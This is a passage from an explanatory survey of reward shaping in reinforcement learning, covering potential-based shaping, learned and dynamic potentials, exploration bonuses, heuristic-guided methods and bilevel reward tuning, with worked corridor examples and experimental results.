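Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step. He later explained that this fails because the sum then ends one step sooner, so the leftover term contains the potential of the second-to-last state, and the same error can occur there. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends fixes the error. The shaping reward on the final step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up, which is why the robot received 0.5 and not 1 for stepping from B to the goal.

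The potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the attempt. Suppose the corridor has an alcove beside A with a potential of 2, and attempts stop after five moves. A robot that steps into the alcove and waits keeps 0.9⁵ × 2, or 1.18, which is more than the 0.9 for reaching the goal. With a limit of eight moves or more, discounting would bring this leftover below 0.9. Without discounting, the leftover would never shrink, and waiting in the alcove would beat reaching the goal under any limit. Setting the alcove's potential to zero when time runs out fixes this, and the alcove can keep its potential of 2 while the attempt continues.

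Grześ's correction also matters when there are multiple agents. Potential-based shaping normally preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no single agent gains by deviating. Grześ argues that a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can create a new equilibrium.

### Advice about actions

People often know which action is good without knowing how much a state is worth. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the method to potentials that depend on both state and action. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action the agent takes.

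The terms still cancel, but the shift in an action's value is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state. Suppose the designer wants to encourage the robot to go forward from B, and sets Φ(B, forward) to 0.5 and all other potentials to zero. Under the true reward, going forward from B is worth 1, and going back and then taking the direct route is worth 0.81. The shaping reward lowers the learned value of going forward to 0.5 and leaves the value of going back at 0.81, so a robot that picks the action with the larger value goes back.

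Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the agent has to add the potential back before it chooses an action. It should pick the action with the highest sum of learned value and Φ(s, a), which restores the comparison to 1 against 0.81. This step is unnecessary when the potential depends only on the state, because it would add the same number to every action's value.

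### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. The early proofs assumed that each state's potential stays fixed. Devlin and Kudenko removed that restriction in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012).

The condition is that the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the value used when it arrived. Say the robot arrives at B when Φ(B) is 0.5, and the designer's program raises Φ(B) to 0.8 before the robot leaves. The shaping reward for leaving must still subtract 0.5. If it does, the intermediate terms cancel as before, and the only term left from the start of the attempt is the potential the first state had at that moment. Designers can therefore learn a potential alongside the policy.

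### A conversion that turned out to be ordinary addition

Potentials that depend on actions and change over time seemed to make it possible to convert any reward for good actions into potential-based form. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015).

Writing potentials by hand can be difficult. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, then without discounting the difference in potential is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no encouragement for that step.

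Their method learns the potential. A second value function, Φ, trains on the expert's reward with its sign reversed, while the agent learns the main task. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −(expert's reward) + γ × (average of Φ at the next step)

and rearranging shows that the shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals the expert's reward on average. The agent seemed to receive the advice as the expert gave it, with the guarantee still in place. Because the potential depends on actions, the agent has to add something back when it chooses, and Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that this was the potential's initial value. If Φ started at zero, no correction would be needed.

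The method was tested on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner and advice that rewarded every move right or down. Adding the advice directly to the true reward made the agent worse over time, as it discovered a cycle of moves that gave it positive reward. With the conversion, the agent learned faster than one without advice.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error five years later, with Harutyunyan as a co-author. The initial potential is the right correction only for the first action of an attempt, and after that the agent has to add back the current potential. An agent that leaves it out is in effect maximising the plain sum of the true reward and the expert's reward again. This happens because Φ is trained on the expert's reward with its sign reversed, so subtracting Φ from an action's true value adds the total expert reward that will follow. A reward that reaches the agent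 intact on average will distort its choices as an ordinary bonus would.

To demonstrate the failure, Behboudian and colleagues used a 2 × 2 grid with bad advice, which gave the agent a point for each move away from the goal. With the published method, the agent did not converge to the best policy, even when they made it explore more. It did converge when they added the current potential back. But this correction defeated the method's purpose, because with good advice the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without any advice. They proposed instead leaving the reward alone and biasing the agent's choices towards the advice, fading the bias out during training.

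### Exploration bonuses that depend on history

Many auxiliary rewards encourage exploration, for example by favoring states the agent has rarely seen or cannot yet predict. These rewards can also cause reward hacking. Forbes and colleagues describe the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching a screen of random images.

Such a bonus depends on everything the agent has seen in training, so designers cannot write it as a difference between fixed potentials. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes and colleagues let the agent collect its bonuses during an attempt, then subtract them all on the last step, adjusting for discounting. If an agent at γ = 0.9 receives bonuses of 0.2 and 0.1 on its first two moves and the attempt ends on the third, the deduction is 0.2/0.81 + 0.1/0.9, or about 0.36. The discounted total of the bonuses and the deduction is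 then zero, whatever the agent did.

The deductions that cancel earlier bonuses can become very large in long attempts. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 on the first of 1,000 moves requires a deduction of about 2,300 on the last. A more general version of the method deducts each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the attempt if that comes sooner. A delay of zero removes the shaping entirely, and a delay longer than the attempt gives the original method.

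The proof assumes that the bonus for a move does not depend on anything the agent does later. Otherwise, an action could affect the bonuses for earlier moves in the same attempt. This assumption rules out most rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much influence the agent's actions have over its future. Forbes and colleagues report that, in two small test environments, the methods stopped agents from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up training.

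*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that these methods did no better than the untreated bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The paper proposes an alternative that drops the potential form. The algorithm estimates the true return and the bonus return that each action leads to, and it adjusts the bonus only if the bonus would change which action is best. It lowers the bonus just enough to keep a worse action from coming out ahead, and raises it for any of the best actions that would otherwise fall behind. Two policies can therefore receive different bonus totals.

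This doesn't contradict the converse of Ng, Harada and Russell, because the adjustment uses information about the particular task. Using that information also makes the guarantee harder to rely on, because the proof for the ideal version assumes correct values for the best policy, while the agent in training has only its own estimates. Even so, agents trained this way outperformed those with the unadjusted bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

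### A guarantee about where the agent ends up

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) offers a weaker guarantee, called final-volume-preserving shaping, for tasks where designers care about the final result and not the route. The final volume is the smallest set of states that the best policy is certain to reach and stay in after some finite time. An added reward meets this guarantee if the best policy under the new reward ends up somewhere inside the original final volume, even if it takes a different route or longer to get there.

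Their main theorem covers tasks where the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a goal region and 0 elsewhere. Designers may replace the zeros with any rewards up to some limit Δ below 1. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy still ends up in the goal region.

An agent that stays outside the region forever earns at most Δ per step, while an agent that goes to the region and stays there earns 1 per step from its arrival onwards. The second agent earns a higher discounted total if the discount factor is close enough to 1. If the original best policy is certain to have settled in the region after t₀ steps, a discount factor above Δ raised to the power 1/(t₀ − 1) is enough. For a Δ of 0.5 and a t₀ of 100, that is about 0.993. A smaller discount factor is enough if the added rewards rise steadily along the way, because the agent then never has to accept a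 lower reward to reach the goal.

The theorem applies only if the agent can stay at the goal and keep collecting reward, as the trail-riding bicycle robot could. It does not apply to the three-place corridor, where reaching the goal ends the attempt and the agent collects no further reward.

Giving up the stronger guarantee can make learning faster. Potential-based shaping cancels the reward for reaching a promising position when the agent leaves it, so an agent that passes through a good position early in training may learn nothing from the visit. Schubert and colleagues compared their method with potential-based shaping on a simulated robot that had to push a box across a table to a target. Both methods used the same approximate plan, which the robot could not follow exactly because of noise in its movements. Some agents trained with their method succeeded consistently after about 300 attempts,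 but none did with potential-based shaping or with the sparse reward alone.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

This kind of shaping still requires a potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to construct it. The designer writes a short description of the goal. During training, the program repeatedly shows the model two images of the robot's surroundings and asks which is closer to the goal. A second, smaller network learns from the answers to give each image a score, which serves as the potential.

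They followed Grześ in setting the potential to zero when an attempt ends. They also kept it below 0.9 so that the reward of 1 for reaching the goal would still be positive after subtracting the agent's previous potential.

The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and their answers were often poor. Across seven simulated robot tasks, their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%; always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. One model picked the second image at least 80% of the time, whichever order the images came in. Even so, in every task, agents with the learned potentials did better than agents with only the sparse reward, though only slightly in the two tasks where the models' answers were no better than chance.

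Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the scores from such a network directly to the sparse reward, without turning them into potential differences. They tested this on five of the tasks. It worked about as well as the potentials for opening a window and opening a microwave, but in the other three tasks it interfered with learning, and agents could settle on worse policies.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate to open a door. Agents that received only wrong answers were rewarded for moving away from success, and early in training they tended to do worse than agents with no shaping. They still learned to open the door, and eventually overtook the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading rewards may have made the agents explore more. They attribute the recovery partly to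 the exploration built into the learning algorithm, since an agent had to get the door open on its own before it could learn anything from the sparse reward.

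## Why an unchanged optimum does not settle what is learned

An auxiliary reward of zero satisfies Premise B because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does nothing for Premise C, attainment. In the simulated robot tasks of Müller and Kudenko, agents that trained on the sparse reward alone and happened to reach the goal soon learned the best policy. Many others never reached it, and their return stayed at zero throughout training. Potential-based shaping should help these agents reach the goal, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, because the theorem describes the best policy and training may stop long before finding one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls the guarantee "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement" and adds that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

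### A potential works like a set of starting guesses

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking each action in each state. After every move, it shifts one estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate shifts.

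Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One starts with zeros in its table and receives shaping rewards in addition to the true reward. The other receives only the true reward, but its estimates for each state s start at Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same moves, every update changes both tables by the same amount. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's update. The second learner's update includes the same quantity because it subtracts the current state's estimate, which contains Φ(s), from γ times the next state's estimate, which contains Φ(s′).

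In the three-place corridor with a potential of 0.5 at B, a shaped robot receives 0.45 for stepping from A to B. With α at 0.5, its estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.225. The unshaped robot receives nothing for the step, but its table already gives B a value of 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting, so its estimate also rises to 0.225. Its estimates at B will always be 0.5 higher than the shaped robot's. Since the gap is the same for every action at B, it doesn't change which action has the highest estimate. The two robots therefore behave alike under any rule that depends only on differences between estimates, which includes the most common ways of adding random exploration.

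Reviewing shaping methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks or for every learning rule. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it does not hold when the potential changes during training, although the best policy stays the same.

### How a bad potential can keep an agent from the goal

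Starting guesses stop mattering with enough experience, but they also influence which experience the agent gets. In the corridor example, the mistaken potential is 2 at A and zero elsewhere, and the direct route remains best. By Wiewiora's result, the robot learns as if it had started with estimates of 2 for every action at A and 0 for every action at B.

Suppose the robot steps back on its first visit to B. Its estimate for stepping back rises above zero, because A looks valuable, while its estimate for going forward stays at zero. Later updates shrink the estimate for stepping back but never bring it to zero. A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate will therefore never take the last step to the goal. It needs a random exploratory move to get there, and in a longer corridor with the same fault at every place, it would need several in a row. Without shaping, it would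 have chosen at random between equal estimates and soon found the goal.

Wiewiora draws a similar lesson from earlier work on starting estimates. If they are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas if they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates have not yet fallen. For small problems, Wiewiora recommends starting the table of estimates at the potential and skipping the shaping rewards.

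A flawed potential can also look helpful at first. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, used the mountain car problem, where a weak car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. One of their potentials rewarded progress to the right, towards the goal, although the car must first go left. In the first fifth of training, the policy learned with this potential took an average of 379 steps to finish, against 785 without shaping. In the last fifth, it took 290 steps, against 185 without shaping. The training data came from actions chosen at random, so the potential could not have misdirected exploration. It must have distorted the value estimates, and 100 attempts were not enough to correct them.

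### The same potential with different starting values

Even the ideal potential can fail if the starting estimates don't suit it. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used V* as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid, so that every correct move earned zero and every wrong one earned less. An agent whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 moves.

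If the agent's estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps many times, before the correct one stands out. If they start at −1, the first action it tries looks better than the others even if it is wrong, and the agent keeps repeating it.

On the first visit to a state, an action's estimate rises only if its reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the common starting estimate. A helpful potential puts moves towards the goal above this threshold and all other moves below it. Since designers can't easily set the starting estimates of a neural network, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except those where an attempt ends, which adds b to the shaping reward for every ordinary move. If r is the usual true reward per move, the right shift is

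b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

An experiment tested this on a grid at γ = 0.95, with a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the experiment used starting estimates Q₀ of −1, 0 and 1. For each estimate, only the matching shift b led to the best policy within 250,000 moves. The matching shifts were small, with b only 0.05 when Q₀ was 1.

The results were less reliable when the agent lost a point per move. If Q₀ is 0, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers the potential by 20. The potential must still be zero wherever an attempt ends, so the agent gains about 20 points for ending it anywhere, including by running out of time. Some runs learned the task very quickly. Others kept returning to a place where an earlier attempt had timed out, and did not find the goal in the time available. The added points come to the same discounted total of 20 however the attempt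 goes, so Premise B held in every run, but Premise C failed in some.

Müller and Kudenko then trained neural networks on two standard problems. In Cart Pole, the agent earns a point for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. With shifts of zero or below, shaped agents reliably learned faster than unshaped ones and ended with a better policy. With positive shifts, shaped agents failed almost at once, probably because such a shift gives a large reward for ending the attempt, and ending early in Cart Pole means failing. In their version of mountain car, which cost a point per step, only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 did best, as the formula predicts. In both problems, the shift did not change how the states ranked by potential.

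A shift can't fix every problem. With discounting, an agent that stays at a high potential gets a slightly negative shaping reward, and a small increase in potential may not be enough to make that reward positive. At γ = 0.95 and a potential of 0.5, a move has to raise the potential by more than about 0.026 to earn a positive shaping reward, so an agent that approaches the goal in smaller steps is penalised slightly for each one. Müller and Kudenko reduced this problem by making the potential grow exponentially.

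### Where shaping drops out of the update

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. If the potential is zero wherever attempts end, the shaping rewards from state s onwards add up to −Φ(s). REINFORCE therefore uses G − Φ(s) in place of G, the true return from s.

Subtracting Φ(s) makes no difference to the average update. REINFORCE multiplies the return by ∇log π(a|s), the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. Averaged over the actions the policy might choose, the potential contributes

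−Φ(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −Φ(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Researchers call a number like Φ(s), which they subtract from the return and which depends only on the state, a baseline. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, rely on this cancellation for language models. They show that the log-probability a fine-tuned model gives to each token equals a reward for that token plus the change in a value function. The value function then acts as a baseline, and they can train on the log-probabilities without estimating it.

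A baseline can still change how noisy the updates are. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, where one gives a return of 1 and the other gives 0. The table shows the update to the policy's preference for the better action, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Potential of the state | Update after the better action | Update after the worse action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
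| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

A potential of 0.5, the state's true value under this policy, removes the noise entirely. A potential of 10 leaves the average unchanged but adds so much noise that an agent with a limited number of attempts may never recover that average. Many policy-gradient methods already use a learned estimate of each state's value as a baseline, so a good potential helps them less.

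The cancellation also means that, when updates use full returns, shaping can't help an agent that never reaches the goal, even if the potential is perfect. The agent's true return is zero on every attempt, so its shaped return from any state s is −Φ(s) whatever it does, and on average the updates don't change the policy. Shaping does affect methods that replace the later part of a return with a learned estimate, and it can help or hurt them. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), a study of a running robot, notes that shaping has no effect on the policy gradient in theory, but that choices about function approximation and exploration can keep real algorithms from reaching the optimum in reasonable time.

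Some methods for training language models remove even the effect on noise. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each by how far its total reward is above or below the group's average. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) gives the formula as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / F

where F is either the standard deviation of the group's rewards or simply 1. All the responses start from the same prompt, so with no discounting and a final potential of zero, shaping changes every total by −Φ(prompt). If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 and the prompt's potential is 0.3, the totals become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and each response is still exactly 0.5 above or below it. The spread is the same too, so shaping has no effect at all.

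An auxiliary reward can affect this kind of training only if its total differs between responses, and then the invariance argument no longer covers it. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, adds the difference in potential between two points in an attempt. The potential at a point is the outcome reward that a probe of the model would receive there. *TACO* cites the invariance theorem in support but describes this as a soundness argument, not an end-to-end guarantee, because the algorithm applies the signal to whole attempts.

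The guarantee is therefore most reliable where shaping helps least. In Q-learning, the potential affects early estimates, which influence what the agent tries next, so a good potential can help and a bad one does harm. After Behboudian and colleagues corrected the learned-potential method, it had the guarantee but no longer learned quickly. In a later comparison on 29 tasks, potential-based shaping did not help.

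### Shortening the horizon

Bahrpeyma separates the question of whether a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original one from whether the shaped problem is easier, and notes that there is much less theory on the second question. One answer is that shaping helps if it lets the agent look less far ahead. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) describes a widely used policy-gradient method in these terms. The method in effect reshapes the rewards with its own value estimates, which brings an action's delayed effects forward, and then discounts more steeply to reduce noise from distant rewards. The steeper discount introduces bias if the value estimates are wrong.

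Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a method, HuRL, around this trade-off. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at V*. The agent then trains with

reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, this is the original problem. At λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and trusts the heuristic for everything after that. If the heuristic is exactly V*, looking one step ahead is enough. In the corridor, a step from A to B then scores 0.9 and waiting at A scores 0.81. Ordinary potential-based shaping with V* also makes the right action visible at once, but the algorithm doesn't know this and goes on working out long-term consequences.

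HuRL does not subtract the heuristic when the agent leaves a state, so a wrong heuristic can change which policy is best. If the heuristic h is 2 at A and zero elsewhere, the best policy from A is to wait there for any λ below about 0.92. HuRL therefore raises λ towards 1 during training, which restores the original problem at the end.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the true return a policy loses is the sum of two terms. One, the regret, comes from solving the shortened problem imperfectly, and the other, the bias, comes from having changed the problem. If h is within ε of V* in every state, ignoring any constant offset, the bias is at most

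ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, that is about 35ε. Few designers could guarantee a small error in every state, so Cheng and colleagues also give a less demanding condition. They call a heuristic improvable if every state has some action for which r + γh(s′) is, on average, at least h(s). Such a heuristic never overestimates the return the agent can obtain, and the bias depends only on how much it undervalues the states along the best route. The faulty heuristic in the corridor is not improvable, because no action at A is worth more than 1.8.

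An improvable heuristic is not necessarily a good one. In a ten-state chain where the best policy always moves right, Cheng and colleagues compared the value functions of a random policy and a short-sighted policy as heuristics. Both are improvable, as any policy's value function is. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values made the better heuristic because they rose and fell along the chain as V* does. HuRL found the best policy with the random policy's values at a λ of 0.5 or lower, but did not find it with the short-sighted policy's values at 0.5.

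Cheng and colleagues also tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs of each. On the sparse-reward task, HuRL reached the best performance much sooner than a standard algorithm, which struggled with or without potential-based shaping. On the other four, HuRL usually learned faster, but the gain was minor in one and it may have settled on a worse policy in another. Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping, which they attribute partly to the algorithm's sensitivity to the scale of rewards. On a hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, and values above 0.98 did worse. The best agent there never fully switched to the original problem, so the guarantee for λ = 1 did not apply to it.

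### Ruling out places to search

Guidance can also help by showing the agent where it doesn't need to explore. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analysed this in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* for agents that explore optimistically, meaning they add a bonus to the estimate for any action they have rarely tried. The designer supplies a rough value Ṽ(s) for each state and a factor β of at least 1, and the theory assumes that the true value V*(s) never exceeds βṼ(s). The algorithm caps its own estimates at βṼ(s) and scales the exploration bonuses by Ṽ, rather than adding Ṽ to the reward.

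If a state's rough value is 0.3 and β is 2, the state can be worth at most 0.6. An agent that can get 0.9 by going elsewhere can ignore that state and everything reachable only through it. With β at 4, the limit is 1.2, so the agent has to explore the state.

Gupta and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret, here the total true return lost during training. Its main term grows with the square root of the number of states that the ceilings do not rule out, rather than the total number of states. Ruling out half the states would cut that term by about 29%. The ceilings also reduce how much long attempts add to the limit, because the bonuses no longer have to allow for the largest return imaginable.

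As long as the assumption holds, no state's ceiling is below its true value, so the agent never has reason to abandon the best route. If a ceiling is too low somewhere on that route, the agent may abandon it, and more data won't help because the ceiling still applies. A designer can guard against this by choosing a large β, but the ceilings then rule out less.

In the maze simulations by Gupta and colleagues, the gains were largest when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because it could rule out the other half. The gains were much smaller when it started at one end, with only one way to go. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values slowed learning, especially in corridors with only a few paths to the goal. The rough values were made by multiplying the true V* by random factors, so the simulations tested the method with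 a known amount of error. A designer with a new task doesn't know V*, and so can't check which β is safe. Gupta and colleagues also tested an algorithm that chooses β during training by comparing the returns from several candidates. It performed about as well as when β was known in advance if the errors were moderate, and worse as they grew.

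## Giving the true reward priority through constraints, schedules and separate policies

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy unchanged by making the intermediate reward's total the same whatever the agent does, which often leaves it little to contribute. Other methods let a flawed intermediate reward influence which behaviour earns the most, and use a schedule, a search, a second policy or a constraint to keep the true reward in charge. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) argue for this change of aim in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. They write that this invariance only ensures that training is unbiased, whereas designers add intermediate rewards to train a better policy than they could without them.

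### Fading the aid out

After Behboudian and colleagues found the error in learned potentials, they proposed a simpler method called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent keeps two tables. The first, Q, estimates the true return of each action and learns from the true reward alone. The second, U, estimates the total advice reward that would follow each action. When the agent exploits what it knows, it picks the action with the highest

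Q(s, a) + ξU(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every attempt until it reaches zero. If C is 50, the advice has half its original weight after 25 attempts and none after 50.

Bad advice can send the agent to the wrong places, but it never enters Q, so the agent has no false values to unlearn. On the 2 × 2 grid, PIES still found the best policy when advised to move away from the goal. With good advice, it learned faster than an unaided agent, both there and in two larger tasks. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C, which sets how fast the advice fades, to suit the quality of the advice, using 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good. On a new task, designers who want protection from bad advice don't know how good their advice is, so they would have to guess C.

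Once ξ is zero, the agent learns from the true reward alone, so Premise B (non-interference) holds for any advice. Premise C (attainment) depends on how the earlier advice has affected the agent. Tabular PIES is fairly safe here. A policy-gradient learner that received the aid as reward is less safe, because it has only its policy, which the aid has shaped directly.

Suppose a large bonus has taught such a learner to shuttle between A and B in the three-place corridor, so that at B it steps back 99.9% of the time. The designer then removes the bonus. In a ten-move attempt the robot visits B five times, so it reaches the goal in about one attempt in 200. The reward is now correct, but the robot rarely receives it, and attempts that score zero do nothing to change its habit. Starting again would have been better, since a robot that tosses a coin at every move reaches the goal in 86% of attempts.

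Forbes and colleagues found a different problem when they tested a fade in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They applied the schedule to random network distillation (RND), a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and scaled the bonus in the reward instead of biasing the choice of actions. The bonus reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped quickly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. The researchers also trained agents that kept the bonus throughout, and gradually phased in their own adjustment to it. These agents finished ahead of agents with the plain bonus, so the bonus was apparently still useful in the second half of training.

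Fading can work well elsewhere. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 61 Atari games and found that shrinking the RND bonus over time worked better overall than keeping it constant. But the right time to withdraw an intermediate reward varies from task to task, and a fixed schedule cannot adjust to the agent's progress.

### Choosing the aid by the true return it produces

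A designer can instead train agents on several candidate rewards and keep the one whose agents earn the most true return. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) define the optimal reward as the one that produces the highest expected fitness, their term for the measure of success, when an agent learns from it. The definition is relative to a given learning agent, fitness measure, set of possible reward functions and range of environments. Sorg and colleagues used the same idea to find the reward that helped their short-sighted bird.

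In one of Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiments, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step it is not hungry. Eating satisfies hunger for one step but fails if the agent is thirsty. After drinking, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Drinking earns no fitness directly.

The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and measured fitness over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave 1 for being fed and thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. It therefore penalised thirst by 0.04 while the agent was hungry, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one included such a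 penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some reward functions made drinking worth more than eating, so the agent avoided thirst but stayed hungry.

This approach uses the true reward only to choose among candidate reward functions, not to train policies. It rejects intermediate rewards that don't help, and because the candidates include rewards based on fitness alone, the search should do at least as well as those rewards, apart from sampling error. The drawback is that each candidate needs its own training runs.

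*Bilevel* methods reduce this cost by adjusting the aid while the agent trains. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give the agent the reward

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where r is the true reward, f is the designer's auxiliary reward and z is a weight that can differ between states and actions. At the lower level, the agent trains on this mixture. At the upper level, the algorithm estimates how a small change in the weights would alter the policy, and through it the true return, and moves the weights in the direction that raises the true return. The two levels take turns.

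Hu and colleagues tested three versions of this bilevel method on a pole-balancing task, where the agent lost a point if the pole fell within 200 steps. When the added reward favoured pushing in the correct direction, its average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 in one version and 1.8 in another. They then reversed the added reward so that it penalised correct pushes. Agents trained on the plain sum of the true and added rewards did badly throughout. With continuous actions, agents trained with two of the bilevel versions were balancing the pole for nearly 180 steps by the end, and those trained with the third for 130. The weights in these versions had become negative, which turned the penalty for correct pushes into a reward.

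An intermediate reward that is exactly backwards contains as much information as a correct one, so a single negative weight is enough to correct it. A simpler version with only one weight for the whole task learned faster than the others when the intermediate reward was entirely right or entirely wrong. It lost this advantage when the intermediate reward was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other.

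*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach with a method called BARFI, which learns the discount factor, an additional reward term, and weights for the true and auxiliary rewards. The upper level maximises the true return minus a penalty that grows with the discount factor. This penalty favours rewards that show almost immediately which actions are good, because only such rewards can train a short-sighted agent to achieve a high true return.

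| Task and auxiliary reward | BARFI | Plain sum | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, rewards the actions of a good policy | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| Pole balancing, rewards the actions of a poor policy | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| Mountain car, rewards the actions of a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Mountain car, rewards speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0 |

The scores are true returns. In pole balancing, plain addition scored slightly higher than BARFI when the added reward was good, but its score collapsed when the added reward was bad. The strange results in the last column come from using an action-dependent reward as a potential without adding it back when choosing actions. Two good actions in a row then earn γ − 1 times the potential, which is negative, so a good added reward discourages good actions. For similar reasons, a bad one can happen to encourage them.

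BARFI also dealt with a repeatable bonus in a grid world. The agent got 50 points each time it entered the centre and 100 for reaching the goal, so it could keep collecting points by circling the centre. BARFI learned a weight that turned the bonus into a penalty.

These methods need enough true reward to tell a good weighting from a bad one. In Hu and colleagues' formula, every term in the upper-level update contains the true value of an action. If no attempt has earned any true reward, the estimated update is zero and the weights stay at 1, which is plain addition. BARFI also starts with plain addition, during a warm-up period before its first adjustment. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) raises the related objection that misleading signals can hold the agent back while an algorithm is still learning how to shape the agent's reward.

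Even when agents earn some true reward, it may be too rare to show which of two training aids works better. If agents trained with one aid succeed in 3% of attempts and agents trained with the other succeed in 1%, it takes about 400 attempts with each for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the rates are 0.03% and 0.01%, it takes about 40,000 attempts with each. The pole-balancing task was far easier, since an unaided agent with discrete actions already balanced the pole for about 170 of the 200 steps.

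### One policy to explore and another to deploy

A bilevel method still deploys a policy that was trained on a mixture of rewards. Designers can instead train an explorer on the sum of the rewards and deploy a separate task policy that learns from the explorer's experience. The task policy optimizes only the true reward, so Premise B holds however bad the auxiliary reward is.

The explorer's behavior still determines what data the task policy learns from. Chen and colleagues built a small navigation task in which the agent earns a point for every step it spends at a spot at the top of the map. In a corridor along the bottom, red dots appear in new places on every attempt, so the agent keeps getting an RND bonus for seeing them. Agents trained on the sum of the true reward and the bonus were distracted by the dots and earned less true reward than agents with no bonus. A task policy learning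 from such an explorer's data would have little evidence that the spot at the top was worth visiting.

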